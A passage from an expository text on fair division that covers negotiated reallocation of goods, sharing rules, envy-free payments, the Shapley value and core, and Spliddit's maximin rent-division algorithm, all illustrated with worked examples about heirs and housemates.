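These are worst cases, and a group with limited time may be happy with a nearly efficient allocation. Andersson and Sandholm (2000), in *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, ran experiments comparing sequences of single-good, cluster, swap and multi-agent deals to see which types of deal get closest to an efficient allocation in a limited time.

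Agents who used more than one type of deal reached significantly better allocations, and reached them faster, than agents who used only one. The best sequences contained only single-good and cluster deals. Swaps and multi-agent deals quickly led to poor local optima. Swaps never change how many goods each agent holds, so an agent who starts with nothing can never take part in one.

Andersson and Sandholm also found that the number of deals of a given type did not always fall as negotiation went on, because one deal can make others possible. Agents should therefore try single-good deals again after a successful cluster deal, even if none were available before it. Swaps and multi-agent deals are provably indispensable in some cases, but the experiments suggest starting with simpler deals and turning to complicated ones when those run out.

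### Computing the allocation centrally

Instead of negotiating, the agents can report their values to a mediator or a computer program, which then works out an efficient allocation.

With additive valuations, the program only has to find who values each good most, so for ten heirlooms and three heirs it needs 30 numbers.

If each agent is to receive one good, as when housemates divide bedrooms, the program has to solve a *matching* problem. Assigning the goods one by one can give a poor result. Suppose Ana values two bedrooms at 10 and 9, and Ben values them at 8 and 2. Giving Ana her favourite leaves Ben with the room he values at 2, for a total value of 12. If they exchange rooms, the total is 17.

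One way to find the best matching is to start with any assignment, look for a group of agents who would gain in total by passing their goods round in a circle, like the three agents in the earlier example, and repeat after each trade until no such group is left. The assignment is then efficient. A computer can find the best matching quickly even for large groups, since the standard Hungarian algorithm takes a number of steps roughly proportional to $n^3$.

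For other valuations, the program can use the methods of *combinatorial auctions*, in which bidders name prices for whole bundles. Let $x_{i,S}$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets bundle $S$ and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the values of $x_{i,S}$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \sum_S v_i(S)\,x_{i,S},$$

where every agent gets exactly one bundle, possibly empty, and every good is in exactly one of the chosen bundles. A common method is *branch and bound*. The program tries out partial allocations, calculates an upper limit on what each could lead to, and discards those that cannot beat the best complete allocation so far. This may still take exponentially long, but Endriss and colleagues note that algorithms for combinatorial auctions perform reasonably well in practice.

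Endriss and colleagues compare the two approaches in a 2005 overview. They count the simple communication of auctions as an advantage of the central approach, but note that it may be hard to find an auctioneer with enough computing power, or enough of the agents' trust. They add that central methods tend to be "all or nothing", while every step of a negotiation improves on the last. This contrast is weaker for branch and bound, which can stop early and still return the best allocation it has found, along with an upper limit on how much better another could be.

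Agents can also combine a central calculation with voluntary agreement. If the program finds an allocation with a higher total value than the current one, they can treat the move to it as a proposed deal and negotiate the payments.

### Choosing a method and noticing when negotiation is stuck

For a few goods, the simplest method is to check every allocation. A computer can go through the 59,049 ways of dividing ten heirlooms among three heirs almost instantly. Getting the values is harder, because each heir would have to price 1,023 non-empty bundles. The heirs can reduce this work by first identifying which goods affect one another's value. If none do, ten numbers per heir are enough. If the heirs agree on a division into small blocks, where goods in different blocks don't affect one another's value, they only need to price the bundles within each block.

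With 30 goods there are more than 200 trillion allocations, too many to check. If the agents can describe their synergies briefly and trust someone to do the calculation, an auction solver is the natural choice. If they would rather not reveal so much, they can negotiate, starting with single-good and cluster deals.

When negotiation stops, the agents should check whether they have reached only a local optimum. If valuations are additive and everyone bargains honestly, the allocation is efficient once no single-good deals remain. Otherwise, the lack of such deals proves very little, and the agents' reasons for refusing are more informative. A buyer may offer much more for a set than for its parts, but different people own the parts, as with Ana's camera and lens. An owner may sell only if she is sure of a replacement, as with her car. Or several people may each prefer what someone else has,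 although no two of them want to swap. In each case, the agents should put together a larger deal and propose it if the total gains exceed the total losses.

If the agents have found a deal that raises total value but still can't agree on it, looking for more complicated deals won't solve the problem. Someone may be short of cash, have misstated her values, or be holding out for a better price.

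## Sharing the gain from a deal

Ana and Cara can agree on any price between 30 and 90. They can haggle over it, or they can adopt a rule that fixes the payments for every deal. *How Equitable is Rational Negotiation?* (Estivie, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2006) compares several such rules. The two simplest split the rise in total value equally, but differ in who gets a share.

### Equal shares for the participants or for everyone

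As before, let $G$ be the rise in total value and $g_i$ the change in the value of agent $i$'s goods. *Local sharing* divides $G$ among the $k$ agents whose bundles change. Each of them receives

$$t_i = -g_i + \frac{G}{k},$$

and everyone else receives nothing. *Global sharing* divides $G$ among all $n$ agents, including bystanders, as in the earlier proof that payments can make such a deal acceptable. When Cara sells the house to Ana, local sharing sets the price at 60, so the two of them gain 30 each. Under global sharing, Ana pays 70 and all three gain 20.

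Under both rules, participants can work out the payments from their own values, but for global sharing they also need to know the total number of agents. Bystanders may receive money but never pay.

Estivie and colleagues see local sharing as a reasonable guess at what people would agree on if they bargained. Equal shares maximise the product of the participants' gains. With two participants, equal shares also match the result of the Zeuthen strategy, a bargaining model in which the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession.

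### Splitting deals and choosing their order

Under local sharing, people can change what they get by changing how they trade. The earlier resale of the house follows this rule. Ben buys it for 45 and resells it for 75, earning 30 just for being the intermediary.

Merging deals also changes the shares. Suppose Ana sells Ben a piano, which raises total value by 60, and Cara sells Dora a clock, which raises it by 20. As separate deals, the first sale gives Ana and Ben 30 each and the second gives Cara and Dora 10 each. If the four treat both sales as one deal, each gains 20. Ana and Ben would therefore prefer separate deals, while Cara and Dora would prefer a combined one.

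Global sharing removes these incentives. Over a whole negotiation, each agent gains the total rise in value divided by $n$, whatever deals the group makes. In the house example, everyone gains 20 whether or not Ben temporarily owns the house.

The order of deals can still matter if agents trade one good at a time and get stuck. Estivie and colleagues give an example with three agents and two goods, where one agent owns both goods and total value starts at 100. If the owner first sells a particular good to one agent, negotiation can end at 104, but selling it to the other immediately raises the total to 201. Under global sharing, each agent would gain just over 1 in the first case and almost 34 in the second.

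### Equalising the starting positions

Global sharing adds the same amount to everyone's utility, so it preserves any initial differences. After the sale, Cara has 50 and the other two have 20 each. Ana would rather have Cara's cash than the house she bought for 70.

Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2007), in *Reaching Envy-free States in Distributed Negotiation Settings*, therefore add a payment before the first deal. Each agent pays in the value of the goods she holds, and the group divides the money equally. If $A_0$ is the initial allocation, agent $i$'s transfer is

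$$t_i^0 = -v_i(A_0) + \frac{V(A_0)}{n}.$$

In case B, Cara pays in 30 and gets 10 back, so in effect she pays 10 to each of the others. Then she sells the house to Ana under global sharing:

| | Utility at the start | After the initial payment | After the sale | Sum of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 10 | 30 | −60 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 30 | +30 |
| Cara | 30 | 10 | 30 | +30 |

The initial payment doesn't remove envy by itself. Before the sale, Ana would much rather be in the position of Cara, who has the house and has paid only 20. After the sale, nobody is envious. In Ana's place, Ben would have paid 60 for a house worth 60 to him, and Cara would be 30 worse off than with no house and no money.

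### Why nobody ends up envious

A valuation is *superadditive* if two bundles with no goods in common are always worth at least as much together as separately. It is *supermodular* if a good always adds at least as much value to a bundle as to any subset of that bundle. If the empty bundle is worth 0, every supermodular valuation is superadditive. Additive valuations have both properties.

Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that if all valuations are supermodular and the agents make the initial payment, any sequence of acceptable deals with global sharing ends in an efficient and envy-free outcome. *Achieving Envy-freeness and Equitability with Monetary Transfers* (Aziz, 2020) shows that superadditive valuations are enough for the envy-freeness part of the proof.

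After the initial payment, every agent has a utility of $V(A_0)/n$. Each deal then raises everyone's utility by the same amount, so at any later allocation $A$ they each have $V(A)/n$. The agents keep trading as long as total value can rise, so they end at an efficient allocation $A^*$, where each has $V(A^*)/n$.

Now suppose agent $i$ compares herself with agent $j$, whose transfers add up to $V(A^*)/n - v_j(A^*_j)$. With $j$'s goods and money, $i$ would have

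$$v_i(A^*_j) - v_j(A^*_j) + \frac{V(A^*)}{n}.$$

She envies $j$ only if this is more than $V(A^*)/n$, which means that she values $j$'s bundle more than $j$ does. But since $A^*$ is efficient, giving her $j$'s bundle in addition to her own can't raise total value:

$$v_i(A^*_i \cup A^*_j) \leq v_i(A^*_i) + v_j(A^*_j).$$

Because her valuation is superadditive,

$$v_i(A^*_i) + v_i(A^*_j) \leq v_i(A^*_i \cup A^*_j).$$

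Together, these inequalities give $v_i(A^*_j) \leq v_j(A^*_j)$, so $i$ does not envy $j$.

The last step fails if goods can replace one another. Suppose Ana and Ben each need only one car. Ana values the blue car at 60, the red car at 50 and the pair at 60. Ben values either car, or the pair, at 40. The efficient allocation gives Ana the blue car and Ben the red one, for a total value of 100. To give both a utility of 50, Ana has to pay Ben 10. She then envies Ben, because the red car and the 10 would be worth 60 to her. She values the red car more than Ben does, but giving it to her as well would not raise total value, because she has no use for a second car. Without the payment, neither would envy the other, but Ana would have a utility of 60 and Ben 40.

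In the later article *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet state that the guarantee fails for any class of valuations wider than the supermodular one. This is too strong. Their counterexample has two goods, and with two goods the supermodular and superadditive valuations are the same, but with three they can differ. Suppose a camera is worth 50 with one or both of two lenses, while the camera alone and the lenses alone are worth nothing. This valuation is superadditive but not supermodular, and the proof above still covers it.

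The later article also shows that no other payment rule can achieve the same result if its payments depend only on how each deal changes the agents' values. When all agents have the same valuation, avoiding envy means giving everyone the same utility. Because the payments cannot depend on which deal will be the last, they must keep utilities equal from the start.

Aziz points out that avoiding envy doesn't require full efficiency. The proof only needs an allocation where no agent could raise total value by taking over another's whole bundle. A group that can't find an efficient allocation can therefore still equalise utilities without causing envy, as long as its allocation meets this condition.

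### Whether an owner would agree to the initial payment

Cara starts with a house worth 30 to her and ends with 30 in cash, so she gains nothing from the procedure. She must also pay 20 before anyone buys the house, and if the sale fell through she would be left with the loss. The myopic agents that Chevaleyre and colleagues study refuse even temporary losses, so they would never make this payment voluntarily.

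An owner comes out ahead only if an equal share of the final total value is worth more than the goods she had at the start. If Ana valued the house at 75, everyone would end with 25 and Cara would lose 5. The 2007 paper gives an example with two agents, where the owner values a good at 4 and the other agent values it at 7. The owner will sell only for more than 4, but the outcome is envy-free only if the price is between 2 and 3.5. The initial payment followed by global sharing leaves each agent with 3.5, so the owner loses 0.5.

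The later article avoids the problem by assuming that the initial allocation is random and gives nobody any rights. This suits case A much better than case B. The three heirs could draw lots for the house, make the initial payment and then trade. If Ben won the draw, he would pay 20 to each of the others, leaving everyone with 20, and the sale to Ana would then give each of them 10 more. Each heir would end with 30, whoever won the draw.

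Ana may still object that her third of the inheritance was already worth 30 to her. The same article describes another initial payment, based on a procedure that Bronisław Knaster proposed in the 1940s. It gives each heir a third of what the house is worth to them, plus an equal share of what remains. Ana then ends with 40, Ben with 30 and Cara with 20. All three gain 10 over their original shares, but Cara envies Ben because he has more cash than she does.

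### How much envy remains without the initial payment

Chevaleyre and colleagues also simulated negotiations without the initial payment, so that every step was voluntary. They used 20 agents with additive valuations and between 50 and 500 goods. Each agent wanted 50 randomly chosen goods, valued each of them at a random whole number from 1 to 100, and had no use for the rest. The agents started with a random allocation and made acceptable single-good deals until no more were possible.

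On average, 19 of the 20 agents envied someone at the start. In one run with 150 goods and local sharing, negotiation ended after about 320 deals with very little envy left. Envy fell over time on average, but not after every deal, because a sale that reduces envy between buyer and seller can make a third agent envy one of them. On average over 100 runs, far fewer agents were envious at the end when there were many goods, and global sharing did better than local sharing.

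The number of goods also affects how much the agents compete. With 50 goods, all 20 agents want every good, but with 500, an average of only two agents want each one. Chevaleyre and colleagues acknowledge that their random valuations partly explain the favorable results. A family where everyone wants the same few heirlooms is more like the runs with 50 goods.

Estivie and colleagues instead examined how the worst-off agent fared under three rules for sharing the gain between the two sides of a sale. They simulated five agents with additive valuations and averaged the results over 500 runs. Local sharing left the worst-off agent with 70% of the average utility when there were 60 goods, and 83% when there were 150. A second rule, which gave the poorer side as much of the gain as possible while leaving the richer side barely better off, raised these figures to 84% and 96%.

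A third rule, which required both sides to have the same utility after each deal, backfired because richer agents refused to trade. With 150 goods, average utility reached only half of what was possible, and the worst-off agent got 16% of the possible average.

Agents also do worse when they are left out of deals. In another experiment, where 15 goods had synergies and the agents used local sharing, going from two agents to three reduced average utility by a third but cut the worst-off agent's utility by 65%. Two agents both take part in every sale, but when there are three, one is always left out.

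### Paying people for what they contribute

Equal sharing gives everyone the same share of the gain, whatever they bring to the deal. In case B, Cara brings the house, Ana brings the highest valuation, and Ben brings only a competing offer. The *core* and the *Shapley value*, two concepts from cooperative game theory, account for these differences.

The Shapley value and the core both start from the total value that each possible group could reach by itself. The lecture slides *The Shapley Value and the Core* explain that a group without the seller has a value of 0 because it has nothing to trade. Cara, the seller, has a value of 30 alone. She and Ben can reach 60 together, and any group with both Cara and Ana can reach 90.

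The core consists of all divisions that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. Ana and Cara can reach 90 without Ben, so they must get all of it and Ben gets nothing. Cara must get at least 60, because otherwise she and Ben could both do better by trading with each other. Ana therefore buys the house for a price between 60 and 90. Shapley and Shubik prove in *The Assignment Game I* that, for markets of this kind, the core matches the prices at which supply equals demand. At any price below 60, for example, both Ana and Ben would want the house.

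The core still leaves a range of prices. *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment market* describes Thompson's 1981 proposal to take the midpoint, which favours neither side. In this example the midpoint is 75. Local sharing sets the price at 60, which is just inside the core. That price would fall outside the core if Ben valued the house at 80, because Cara could then turn down Ana's 60 and get more from Ben.

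To calculate the Shapley value, imagine that the three people arrive one at a time and each receives what her arrival adds to the value of the group. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Ana, Cara, Ben | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Ben, Ana, Cara | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Ben, Cara, Ana | 30 | 0 | 60 |
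| Cara, Ana, Ben | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 20 | 5 | 65 |

Ana would therefore pay 70 for the house, 65 to Cara and 5 to Ben. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the axioms that single out this method of division: the whole value goes to those who contribute to it, people in interchangeable positions get equal shares, and when two problems are combined, each person gets the sum of their shares in the two. Lindsay (2017) notes that the method always gives a unique division and balances the budget, but can give part of the gain to losing bidders, as it does here with Ben.

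The rules lead to very different final utilities in case B:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Local sharing | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Global sharing | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Initial payment, then global sharing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Core | 0 to 30 | 0 | 60 to 90 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 5 | 65 |

### Whether a bystander has a claim

Ben's 5 comes entirely from the order in which he arrives after Cara but before Ana. Ana and Cara could reach 90 without him, so he adds nothing to the final total. But his offer lets Cara insist on a price of 60, when she might otherwise have to settle for little more than 30. Cara would therefore have a reason to pay him to bid, and Ana to pay him to stay away. It is debatable whether this bargaining power deserves a reward, but Ben does at least have it because he wants the house.

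The 20 that Ben gets under global sharing can't have the same justification, because he would get just as much if he had no use for the house. The payment reduces his envy of Cara, but if she was the rightful owner, his envy gives him little claim to money.

Ben has a better claim if he is one of the heirs. Moulin (1992) applies the Shapley value to this kind of problem in *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money*. If a group's value is what it could get from the whole house, Ben alone has a value of 60 and Cara alone has 30. The Shapley value then gives Ana 55, Ben 25 and Cara 10. Ben receives five times as much as in case B, although his valuation is the same.

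Even when bystanders have no prior claim, a group that expects to trade often might agree to global sharing in advance, since a bystander to one deal may be the buyer in a later one. Ana and Cara have little reason to accept it for a single sale, because they could leave the group, trade at 60 and keep the 20 that would have gone to Ben.

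## Setting payments so that nobody envies anybody

In case A, the three heirs own the house jointly, so the payments don't have to protect anyone's earlier ownership. If the heirs also know one another's values, they can choose an allocation and calculate transfers that leave nobody envious, without going through a series of deals. For some allocations no such transfers exist, so the heirs need to test their choice first.

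### Which allocations money can repair

Suppose the heirs give the house to Ben. Ana will envy him unless she gets at least 90 more in cash than he does. But Ben values the house at only 60, so he would then envy Ana, which means no transfers can satisfy both.

The *envy graph* turns this into a general test. It has an arrow from each agent $i$ to each other agent $j$, with the weight

$$w(i,j) = v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i).$$

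The weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$ is how much more $i$ values $j$'s bundle than her own before any payments, and it is negative if she prefers her own. When Ben has the house, the arrow from Ana to Ben weighs 90 and the arrow back weighs −60. Together they form a cycle of weight 30.

Halpern and Shah, in *Fair Division with Subsidy*, prove that three statements about an allocation are equivalent:

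- It is envy-freeable, meaning that some set of transfers makes it envy-free.
- No reassignment of its bundles among the agents has a higher total value.
- No cycle in its envy graph has a positive weight.

The slides *Online Fair Division with Subsidy* trace the link between the first two statements back to Aragones in 1995.

To see that the first statement implies the second, suppose that transfers $t_i$ leave nobody envious. Then $v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i) \leq t_i - t_j$ for every pair of agents. Now let the agents exchange bundles, so that each agent $i$ gets the bundle of some agent $\sigma(i)$. Total value changes by

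$$\sum_i \big(v_i(A_{\sigma(i)}) - v_i(A_i)\big) \leq \sum_i \big(t_i - t_{\sigma(i)}\big) = 0,$$

because each transfer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The second statement implies the third because every cycle describes a reassignment in which each agent on the cycle takes the next agent's bundle. The cycle's weight is the resulting change in total value, so it can't be positive.

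Finally, suppose that no cycle has a positive weight. Let $\ell(i)$ be the weight of the heaviest path that starts at agent $i$, counting a path that goes nowhere as 0. This maximum exists because going round a cycle never adds weight. One way to leave $i$ is to step to $j$ and then follow the heaviest path from there, so $\ell(i) \geq w(i,j) + \ell(j)$. If each agent receives $\ell(i)$ in cash, this inequality becomes

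$$v_i(A_i) + \ell(i) \geq v_i(A_j) + \ell(j),$$

which means that $i$ does not envy $j$.

An efficient allocation always passes the test, since no allocation has a higher total value. The heirs can therefore give the house to Ana. But an inefficient allocation can pass too. Suppose Ana values a piano at 50 and a clock at 20, while Ben values them at 40 and 30. If Ana takes both and pays Ben 35, each of them has 35 and neither envies the other. This is inefficient, because each would have 40 if Ben took the clock and Ana paid him 10.

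The theorem also lets a family start with any bundles it likes. *Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations* (2026) points out that matching agents to bundles to maximise total value always produces an envy-freeable allocation. Three heirs who have sorted ten heirlooms into three piles only need to find which of the six ways of assigning the piles has the highest total value. They may still lose some value if they sorted the heirlooms badly.

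The proof does not require valuations to be additive or items to be desirable. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) uses the theorem for items that some agents like and others dislike, such as cooking in a shared household.

Svensson proved in 1983 that an envy-free division exists when each agent receives one object. The result doesn't require quasilinear utility, as long as a large enough sum would persuade anyone to accept one object instead of another. Maskin showed in 1987 that enough money guarantees such a division, and Alkan, Demange and Gale published a model in 1991 that also covers undesirable objects. Halpern and Shah cite a proof by Meertens and colleagues that envy-freeness and Pareto optimality can conflict, however much money is available, when agents can receive several goods and their utility isn't quasilinear.

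### Calculating the payments

The last step of the proof is also a recipe. When Ana has the house, the envy graph has these weights:

| | Towards Ana | Towards Ben | Towards Cara | Heaviest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | | 0 | 60 |
| Cara | 30 | 0 | | 60 |

Cara envies Ana by only 30, but her heaviest path goes through Ben and weighs 0 + 60. Ben needs 60 to stop envying Ana, and once he has it, Cara needs 60 to stop envying him.

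If a sponsor paid these amounts, the total subsidy would be 120, and Halpern and Shah show that no smaller subsidy would be enough. Along any path from agent $i$ to agent $k$, envy-freeness requires each agent's payment to exceed the next agent's by at least the weight of the arrow between them. Adding up these differences shows that $i$'s payment must exceed $k$'s by at least the weight of the path. Subsidies cannot be negative, so $i$ needs at least $\ell(i)$, the weight of the heaviest path starting at $i$. Paying each agent this amount therefore minimizes every agent's subsidy at once, not just the total.

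The heirs have no sponsor, so they subtract the average payment from everyone:

$$t_i = \ell(i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell(j).$$

Subtracting the average, 40, gives transfers of −40 for Ana and +20 each for Ben and Cara. These sum to zero, and nobody becomes envious, because taking the same amount from everyone leaves every comparison unchanged. Halpern and Shah add that this method minimizes the largest payment any agent makes.

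For larger groups, a computer can find the heaviest paths in roughly $nm + n^3$ steps. It can also treat the conditions as a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum subject to inequalities. This is slower, but it lets the family add other conditions, such as the limits on each person's cash that Bredereck and colleagues study.

The same method works for burdens. Suppose three towns need a waste dump, and hosting it would cost them 90, 60 and 30. The third town should host it. Without payments, it would envy each of the others by 30 and they wouldn't envy it, so the smallest subsidies that remove envy are 0, 0 and 30. After subtracting the average subsidy of 10 from each, the first two towns pay 10 each and the host receives 20, which leaves all three 10 worse off.

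### The range of envy-free payments

Twenty each for Ben and Cara is only one possibility. Both of them leave with no goods, so if one received more money, the other would be envious. Every envy-free division therefore pays them the same amount $x$, and Ana pays $2x$. She doesn't envy them if

$$90 - 2x \geq x,$$

which means that $x$ is at most 30. Ben doesn't envy her if $x \geq 60 - 2x$, which means that $x$ is at least 20. Cara's condition only requires 10, so it has no effect. The heirs can choose any payment from 20 to 30.

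With a single good and $n$ agents, the same calculation shows that each loser must get between $1/n$ of the second-highest value and $1/n$ of the highest. If Ana and Ben both valued the house at 90, the only envy-free payment would be 30. A larger gap between the top two values gives the family a wider range of payments to choose from.

### Choosing within the range

The low end of the range favours Ana, who is left with 50 while the others get 20. The heaviest paths produce this low end in general. Alkan, Demange and Gale call it the *money-Rawlsian* solution because it maximises the smallest transfer, much as the philosopher John Rawls judged social arrangements by how well the worst-off do. Their *value-Rawlsian* solution, which later work calls the *maximin* solution, instead maximises the smallest utility among envy-free divisions. Here that means paying Ben and Cara 30 each, which leaves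 everyone with 30.

The case for the lower payment is that it doesn't charge Ana for her own attachment to the house. She pays each of the others 20 because that is a third of what the house is worth to Ben, who would otherwise have had it. If her value rose from 90 to 150, she would keep the whole increase. The lower payment also requires less cash. Elmalem and colleagues note that large payments may force someone to borrow, and that recipients may owe tax on the payments.

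The case for the higher payment is that the house belongs to all three, so none of them has a special claim to the value it creates. But this equal split leaves Ana with exactly what her third of the house was worth to her. Ben can make the same complaint about the lower payment, which gives him 20, the value of his own third. A payment of 25 gives each of the three more than their third was worth to them.

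Equalising utilities can still leave envy. The earlier proof for global sharing showed that equal utilities avoid envy only if nobody values a bundle more than its holder does. Aziz's result on superadditive valuations guarantees such an allocation for heirs who can each take any number of heirlooms. There is no such guarantee for housemates who need one room each, because the person who values a room most may already have a better one.

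### Dividing rooms and rent

In *rent division*, $n$ housemates split a fixed rent and each get one of $n$ rooms, so the payments sum to the rent rather than to zero. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) studies how to choose among the envy-free solutions, using data from Spliddit, a free website that calculated fair divisions.

Their first example shows that an envy-free division can still be unreasonable. Three housemates share an apartment that costs $3, and each takes a different room, which they value at $3 and the other two at nothing. If the first pays the whole rent and the others pay nothing, nobody is envious, because the first has no use for the free rooms. An equal split is also envy-free and much more reasonable.

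Three actual Spliddit users, with a rent of $2,935, reported these values:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 2,227 | 708 | 0 |
| Tenant 2 | 258 | 1,378 | 1,299 |
| Tenant 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 935 |

The efficient assignment gives each tenant the room with her own number. Several sets of rents then avoid envy (amounts rounded to the nearest dollar):

| | Rents for rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Utilities of tenants 1, 2 and 3 |
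|---|---|---|
| Money-Rawlsian | 1,000, 1,000, 935 | 1,227, 378, 0 |
| Maximin | 1,813, 600, 521 | 414, 778, 414 |
| Another solution with the same gap as maximin | 1,571, 722, 643 | 656, 656, 292 |

The money-Rawlsian rents leave tenant 3 paying all that her room is worth to her, although they look the most equal. Under the maximin solution, tenant 2 does much better than the other two. She values her room only 79 more than room 3, so she would envy tenant 3 if her rent were more than 79 above tenant 3's. The group therefore can't raise tenant 2's rent without also raising tenant 3's, and tenant 3 is already one of the two worst-off.

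This is the idea behind the main theorem of Gal and colleagues, that the maximin solution also has the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off person of any envy-free solution. They first show that in a maximin solution, each person who isn't among the worst-off is connected to someone who is by a chain of indifference. The first person is indifferent between her own room and a second person's, the second is indifferent between hers and a third person's, and so on. If some group had no such chain, its members could pay slightly more rent, and everyone else slightly less, without causing envy. That would raise the smallest utility, which is impossible because the maximin solution already makes it as large as it can be without envy.

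Now suppose another envy-free solution had a smaller gap. It can't raise the smallest utility, so the best-off would have to lose more than the worst-off. Somewhere along a chain, a person would then lose more than the next one, whose room she had liked exactly as much as her own. She would now envy that person. The converse of the theorem is false. The solution in the last row of the table also has a gap of 364, but its worst-off tenant has a utility of 292, not 414.

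### What Spliddit's users thought

The algorithm first finds an efficient assignment of rooms, then solves a linear program for the envy-free rents that maximise the smallest utility. Any efficient assignment will do. If rents are envy-free for one, each tenant likes her room in it at least as much as the room she would get in another efficient assignment. Both assignments have the same total value and the same total rent, so every tenant must have the same utility in both.

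Sometimes an envy-free solution requires a negative rent, which means paying someone to take a bad room. Spliddit first looked for a solution without negative rents and allowed them only if there was none. Gal and colleagues report that cases where negative rents help are extremely rare in practice.

Spliddit opened in November 2014 and switched to this algorithm in April 2015, because the previous one sometimes gave results that users found strange. By July 2017, users had created 27,344 rent division problems. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) reports that the site operated until 2022.

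Gal and colleagues selected 1,358 problems from 2015 and, for those with two to four housemates, compared the maximin solution with an arbitrary envy-free one. On average, the maximin solution narrowed the gap between the best-off and worst-off person by 9% of the total rent and made the worst-off person better off by 4% of the rent. It improved both figures in over 90% of cases, although the improvements were smaller for larger groups.

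They also invited 344 people who had used the site in 2015 to take a survey, and 46 took part, for $10 each. Each participant saw two solutions to her own problem, one maximin and one arbitrary, with the same room assignments but possibly different rents. The researchers changed the housemates' names and altered their values by up to 15% to protect their privacy. Participants rated how happy they were with their own result and how fair the result was for the others, on a scale from 1 to 5.

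The maximin solution scored significantly higher on both questions. In one case, the arbitrary solution gave a tenant called Hugo a utility of $21, while his housemates got $186 and $825. He wrote that he seemed to be overpaying. The maximin solution gave all three $344.

The study used a small sample of 46 volunteers, who saw everyone's utilities on screen, which probably drew their attention to inequality. It also compared maximin only with an arbitrary solution, so the results support choosing deliberately among envy-free solutions but don't show whether people would prefer maximin to, say, the money-Rawlsian solution.

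Gal and colleagues acknowledge that some users might object to the maximin solution. Suppose the rent is 1,000, one tenant values the first room at 1,000 and the second at 0, and the other values both at 500. The maximin solution charges the first tenant 750 and the second 250. The first tenant may think it unfair to pay three times as much just because she strongly prefers one room. This is Ana's objection again. The money-Rawlsian solution would satisfy the first tenant by charging each of them 500, but she would then gain 500 while the second tenant gained nothing.

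The algorithm relies on quasilinear utility. Su's 1999 method avoids this assumption by repeatedly asking tenants which room they would choose at given rents. It assumes only that they would rather have a free room than pay for another. Gal and colleagues consider so many questions too cumbersome. Their method needs only one number per room from each tenant, though tenants can gain by misreporting it.

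### Removing envy by hand

Haake, Raith and Su (1999), in *Bidding for Envy-freeness*, designed a procedure that people can carry out without a computer. The group starts with an efficient allocation, and each person pays the value of her own bundle into a pool. If there is a bill, such as the rent, the pool covers it. The group then uses the pool to compensate anyone who envies another person. This may take several rounds, because compensating one person can make another envy her. The procedure specifies whom to pay and in what order, and the total compensation is the smallest that removes all envy. Any money left over goes back to the group.

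Ana pays in 90 for the house and the others pay nothing. Nobody is envious at this point, since in Ana's place Ben would be 30 worse off and Cara would be 60 worse off. The heirs then divide the 90 equally, so Ana's transfer is −60 and the others get 30 each.

The three Spliddit tenants would pay in 2,227, 1,378 and 935, leaving 1,605 after the rent. Tenant 2 envies tenant 3, who has paid 935 for a room that tenant 2 values at 1,299, so tenant 2 gets the difference of 364 as compensation. This makes nobody else envious. Splitting the remaining 1,241 equally gives each tenant about 414. The final utilities are 414, 778 and 414, the same as in the maximin solution.

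In the procedure of Haake and colleagues, everyone starts by paying the full value of her bundle, which leaves her with a utility of 0. The less the group then spends on compensation, the more it has left to share equally, and this equal share is what the worst-off person gets. Using the smallest compensation and dividing the surplus equally therefore keeps the lowest utility high. The method of Halpern and Shah also finds the smallest compensation, but it keeps payments low because everyone starts with her bundle and no money has changed hands.

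The group can also start with an inefficient allocation. The procedure may then lead to a cycle of people who each envy the next, which compensation alone can't eliminate. Giving each person in the cycle the next person's bundle raises total value, and after finitely many such exchanges the group reaches an allocation that payments can make envy-free.

### Knaster's sealed bids and proportional shares

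Knaster's procedure, mentioned earlier as a possible initial payment, gives each heir at least what she considers a fair share, but does not compare her result with anyone else's. A division is *proportional* if each of the $n$ agents values what she gets at no less than $1/n$ of her value for everything.

The heirs submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the house. Ana bids 90 and pays two thirds of it, 60, into a pool. Ben and Cara each take out a third of their own bids, 20 and 10, and all three split the remaining 30 equally. Overall, Ana pays 50, Ben receives 30 and Cara receives 20.

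The table compares this result, which leaves Cara envious of Ben's extra 10, with three envy-free divisions:

| | Transfers for Ana, Ben and Cara | Utilities | Gain over a third of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-Rawlsian | −40, +20, +20 | 50, 20, 20 | 20, 0, 10 |
| Middle of the range | −50, +25, +25 | 40, 25, 25 | 10, 5, 15 |
| Maximin | −60, +30, +30 | 30, 30, 30 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Knaster | −50, +30, +20 | 40, 30, 20 | 10, 10, 10 |

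With additive valuations, balanced envy-free payments are always proportional. An agent who envies nobody has at least as much utility as she would get from any of the $n$ positions, including her own. Adding up these $n$ comparisons,

$$n\,u_i \geq \sum_j \big(v_i(A_j) + t_j\big) = v_i(M),$$

where $M$ is the set of all goods and the transfers cancel out. Her utility is therefore at least a $1/n$ share. The reverse isn't true, as Cara's envy shows.

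With only two heirs and one good, Knaster's procedure avoids envy. In the example from Elmalem and colleagues, where George values an item at 30 and Alice at 20, George would pay Alice 12.5, the middle of the envy-free range from 10 to 15. Envy appears only when at least two people do not receive the good and value it differently.

### Whether envy is the right test

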